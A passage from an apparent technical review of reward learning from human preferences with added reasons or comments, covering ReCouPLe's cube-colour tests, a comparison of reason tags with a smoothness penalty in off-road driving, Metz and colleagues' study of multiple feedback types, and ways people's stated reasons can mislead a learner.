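In two simulated tasks, a running robot and a reaching arm, the method learned faster with 200 labelled pairs than the basic method did with 400. But the simulated teacher commented on the runner's forward speed and the arm's distance from its target, which are the main parts of the true rewards, so the comments revealed much of the reward the method had to learn. The comments were not enough on their own, since the runner's final return was 2,378 with choices and highlights together but 635 with highlights alone.

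In the more relevant test, 40 people judged clips of a robot moving through a corridor with people in it. Half of them only made choices. The other half could also add comments, and they explained their preference in 61 per cent of the cases where they had one. Each group labelled 400 pairs. The policy trained with comments reached a reward of just above 0.8, compared with about 0.6 for choices alone. This difference is substantial, but the groups gave the same number of labels rather than the same amount of time, and writing a comment takes longer than pressing a button.

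Judged against a human reader, GPT-4 identified the features correctly 86 per cent of the time, and about 12 per cent of the features it reported were not in the comment. Inventing a feature is worse than missing one, because it gives credit to a stretch the person never mentioned, while a missed feature only leaves the learner with the plain choice.

### Reasons as directions

Hwang and colleagues' method, ReCouPLe, doesn't use a fixed list of features. A language model turns each reason into a vector, and a trainable network turns each clip into a vector of the same length. The learner splits the clip's vector into a part that points in the direction of the reason and a remainder. Both parts contribute to the clip's return, but the learner must predict the person's choice from the first part alone. In the stricter of two versions, a penalty also keeps the remainder's contribution the same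 for both clips. In the driving example, a comment about clearance would require the clearance part of the return to differ between the clips and the rest to stay equal.

The main test used a robot arm that should always handle the larger of two cubes. In each training task, the larger cube always had the same colour, so a reward model could predict every choice from colour alone. Hwang and colleagues then swapped the colours. The table shows how often the learned reward still favoured the right clip when the task was to pick up the cube:

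| Input and number of training tasks | Choices only | Extra loss for reasons | ReCouPLe, strict version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurements, 2 tasks | 60.0% | 62.0% | 82.0% |
| Measurements, 4 tasks | 70.7% | 70.0% | 77.3% |
| Images, 2 tasks | 16.7% | 29.0% | 70.7% |
| Images, 4 tasks | 53.3% | 80.7% | 96.0% |

The middle method adapts the feature comparisons of Peng and colleagues. It also trains the preferred clip to score higher in the direction of the reason, but still lets the reward depend on colour. This method made almost no difference with measurements but helped considerably with images and four tasks, so the benefit of a reason depends on how the learner uses it. Giving reasons for only a quarter of the choices was enough for most of the gain. The strict version was then right 78.3 per cent of the time with two tasks and measurements.

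A program generated these reasons, which were always true, and in this test every reason was that the cube is larger. Accuracy rose slightly when the experimenters used 16 different phrasings. The results are good evidence that a true reason can stop a reward model from relying on an irrelevant feature. They are weaker evidence about timing, because each clip's vector combines all its steps and a reason applies to the whole clip.

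### Reason tags compared with a simple penalty

In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) tested reasons from real people in a simulator where a vehicle drives off-road to a goal. For each of 350 pairs of clips, a person chose the better clip and ticked one or more reason tags, such as "safe clearance", "shorter path" or "smoothness".

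A neural network first turns the measurements at each step into an internal representation. One output uses this to predict the step reward, and the sum of these rewards, with a discount, predicts the person's choice. A second output predicts the reason tags from the average of the representations over the preferred clip. The full training loss is

L = L_choice + 0.2 L_reasons + 0.001 L_penalty.

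The penalty is the average squared step reward plus the average squared change in reward from one step to the next, so it favours small, smooth rewards. It does not depend on the reasons people give. Nayak and colleagues added it because comparisons of clips do not determine the step rewards.

They trained four reward models, with and without the reasons and the penalty. They then trained policies on the simulator's own reward plus the learned reward, multiplied by a weight of 0.1 or 0.2. Success means reaching the goal without a collision. In the last column, three people who did not know which policy was which compared the resulting routes:

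| Weight | Reward model trained on | Clearance | Success | Preferred by judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Choices | 1.82 | 66.7% | 33.1% |
| 0.1 | Choices and reasons | 1.90 | 73.3% | 65.4% |
| 0.1 | Choices and penalty | 1.80 | 75.0% | 68.3% |
| 0.1 | Choices, reasons and penalty | 1.99 | 78.3% | 67.2% |
| 0.2 | Choices | 1.78 | 65.0% | 23.1% |
| 0.2 | Choices and reasons | 2.01 | 68.3% | 66.6% |
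| 0.2 | Choices and penalty | 2.05 | 81.7% | 81.8% |
| 0.2 | Choices, reasons and penalty | 2.18 | 73.3% | 80.0% |

Adding reasons to choices improved the results in every column, and the judges noticed the difference. But the penalty did better than reasons on success and with the judges at both weights, and it requires no extra work from anyone. With the penalty in place, adding reasons raised success by 3.3 points at the lower weight and reduced it by 8.4 points at the higher one. Nayak and colleagues call choices with the penalty "a strong alternative" to the full method.

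Many of these differences could be due to chance. All the success rates are consistent with 60 attempts per row, which would make the standard error of a difference between two rows about 8 percentage points. Of the gains in success over choices alone, only the 16.7-point gain from the penalty at the higher weight exceeds two standard errors. The judges' verdicts are clearer, but there were only three judges. Reasons and the penalty together gave the largest average clearance at both weights, as one would expect if people often ticked "safe clearance".

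The design also prevents the tags from identifying which steps in a clip are relevant. The second output uses an average over the clip, so the loss for reasons pushes the representation of every step in the same direction with the same strength. If someone ticks "safe clearance", the step in which the vehicle swerves around a rock gets the same push as a step on open ground. The tags do not directly affect the step rewards either. They only encourage the network to represent clearance, and it must still learn from the choices whether clearance is good.

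The penalty doesn't identify which steps deserve credit either, because it favours dividing the reward equally. Suppose two steps are together worth 1. If one gets the whole reward, the penalty is 0.5 for size plus 1 for the change between steps. If each gets half, the penalty is 0.25. The policies still improved, possibly because the simulator's own reward already covered reaching the goal and avoiding collisions, so a smoother learned reward interfered with it less.

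Since a penalty without any information about the person worked so well, the reason tags may also have helped mainly by making it harder for the network to fit noise. To test this, one could shuffle the tags between clips and train again. If the shuffled tags worked as well as the real ones, the content of the reasons would not have caused the improvement.

### Descriptions and mixtures of feedback

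Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, compared six kinds of feedback in ten simulated environments: six with walking, running or swimming robots, one with a robot arm and three with cars on a road. They simulated all the feedback from the true reward or from policies trained on it:

- *Ratings* score a segment from 1 to 10.
- *Comparisons* choose between two segments.
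- *Demonstrations* show good behaviour.
- *Corrections* replace a segment with a better one.
- *Descriptions* give the value of a group of similar states and actions.
- *Descriptive preferences* choose between two such groups.

Descriptions and descriptive preferences generally produced the best policies, although demonstrations worked best for the swimming robot. Descriptions were also more robust to errors than most other kinds of feedback.

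Unlike a comment such as "it kept its distance", these descriptions came from a program that sorted all the recorded steps into 10,000 groups and reported the average true reward in each. Each description is a scalar label for a typical step, so the learner has no credit to divide. Descriptive preferences are a fairer comparison with pairwise choices, because both record only which of two things is better. The success of descriptive preferences suggests that comparing kinds of steps can work better than comparing segments of up to 50 steps, if the teacher can judge single steps reliably. People may not be able to do this, and Metz and colleagues acknowledge that such feedback would be hard to collect.

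The advantage also depended on having many labels. When the experimenters reduced the number, pairwise comparisons of segments lost relatively little usefulness, while ratings and descriptions became noticeably less useful. The drop for descriptions may be partly because the experimenters kept a random sample of the 10,000 small groups instead of sorting the steps into fewer, larger ones.

Mixing kinds of feedback gave uneven results. Metz and colleagues trained a separate reward model on each kind and averaged the predictions. For one running robot, the mixture matched the best single kind. For a two-legged walker, it did no better than the average single kind and sometimes did worse. In an earlier test on the running robot, every pair of kinds that left out corrections did better than either kind alone. Including corrections, which worked worst there, tended to reduce the benefit. More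 kinds of feedback therefore help only if the learner can identify the unreliable ones. Weighting each model by its own uncertainty estimate did not solve this problem.

### When reasons mislead

People may not know why they preferred a clip. Someone might choose the faster robot because it looked more competent, then write that it seemed safer because safety sounds like a better reason. A learner that treats the comment as accurate would move credit from speed to clearance, with more confidence than if it had seen only the choice. In the simulations and the mushroom study, the reasons were true by design, so those results don't show what happens when people give mistaken reasons.

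Researchers could check a person's reasons against later choices. If someone says that clearance mattered most, the next pair could contrast a clip with more clearance and one that is slightly faster. A person who repeatedly chooses the faster clip probably gave the wrong reason, and the learner could then rely less on that person's comments. These checks would use up some comparisons, but the answers would also help determine the weights directly.

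Fixed lists can also omit the feature a person cares about. Suppose the tags are clearance, path length and smoothness, and a person dislikes a route because the robot blocked a doorway. They can pick the nearest tag or none, and either answer is misleading if the learner treats unnamed features as irrelevant. Free text lets the person mention the doorway, but the method in *PREDILECT* still has to match the comment to a list. When the researchers restricted that list to safety features, the trained robot kept a greater distance from people, so the choice of list can change what the robot learns from the same comments.

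Some preferences do not divide into features. Peng and colleagues give the example of a person who prefers a football to a basketball without caring about size, colour or bounciness. Features can also interact. A person may like a fast robot in an empty hall but dislike a fast one near people, so a single weight for speed would be wrong in one of those settings. A learner given the comment "it moved at a slower pace" would lower the reward for speed everywhere unless it also took the surroundings into account.

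Most of these methods also require researchers to know the relevant features in advance and measure them at every step. When that is possible, a method such as CRED can often find the weights from a few well-chosen comparisons, without asking for reasons. Reasons could be more valuable for rewards learned from images or raw text, where nobody has listed the features. The image tests by Hwang and colleagues are encouraging, but they used simulated reasons, and the tests with real people used short lists of known features.
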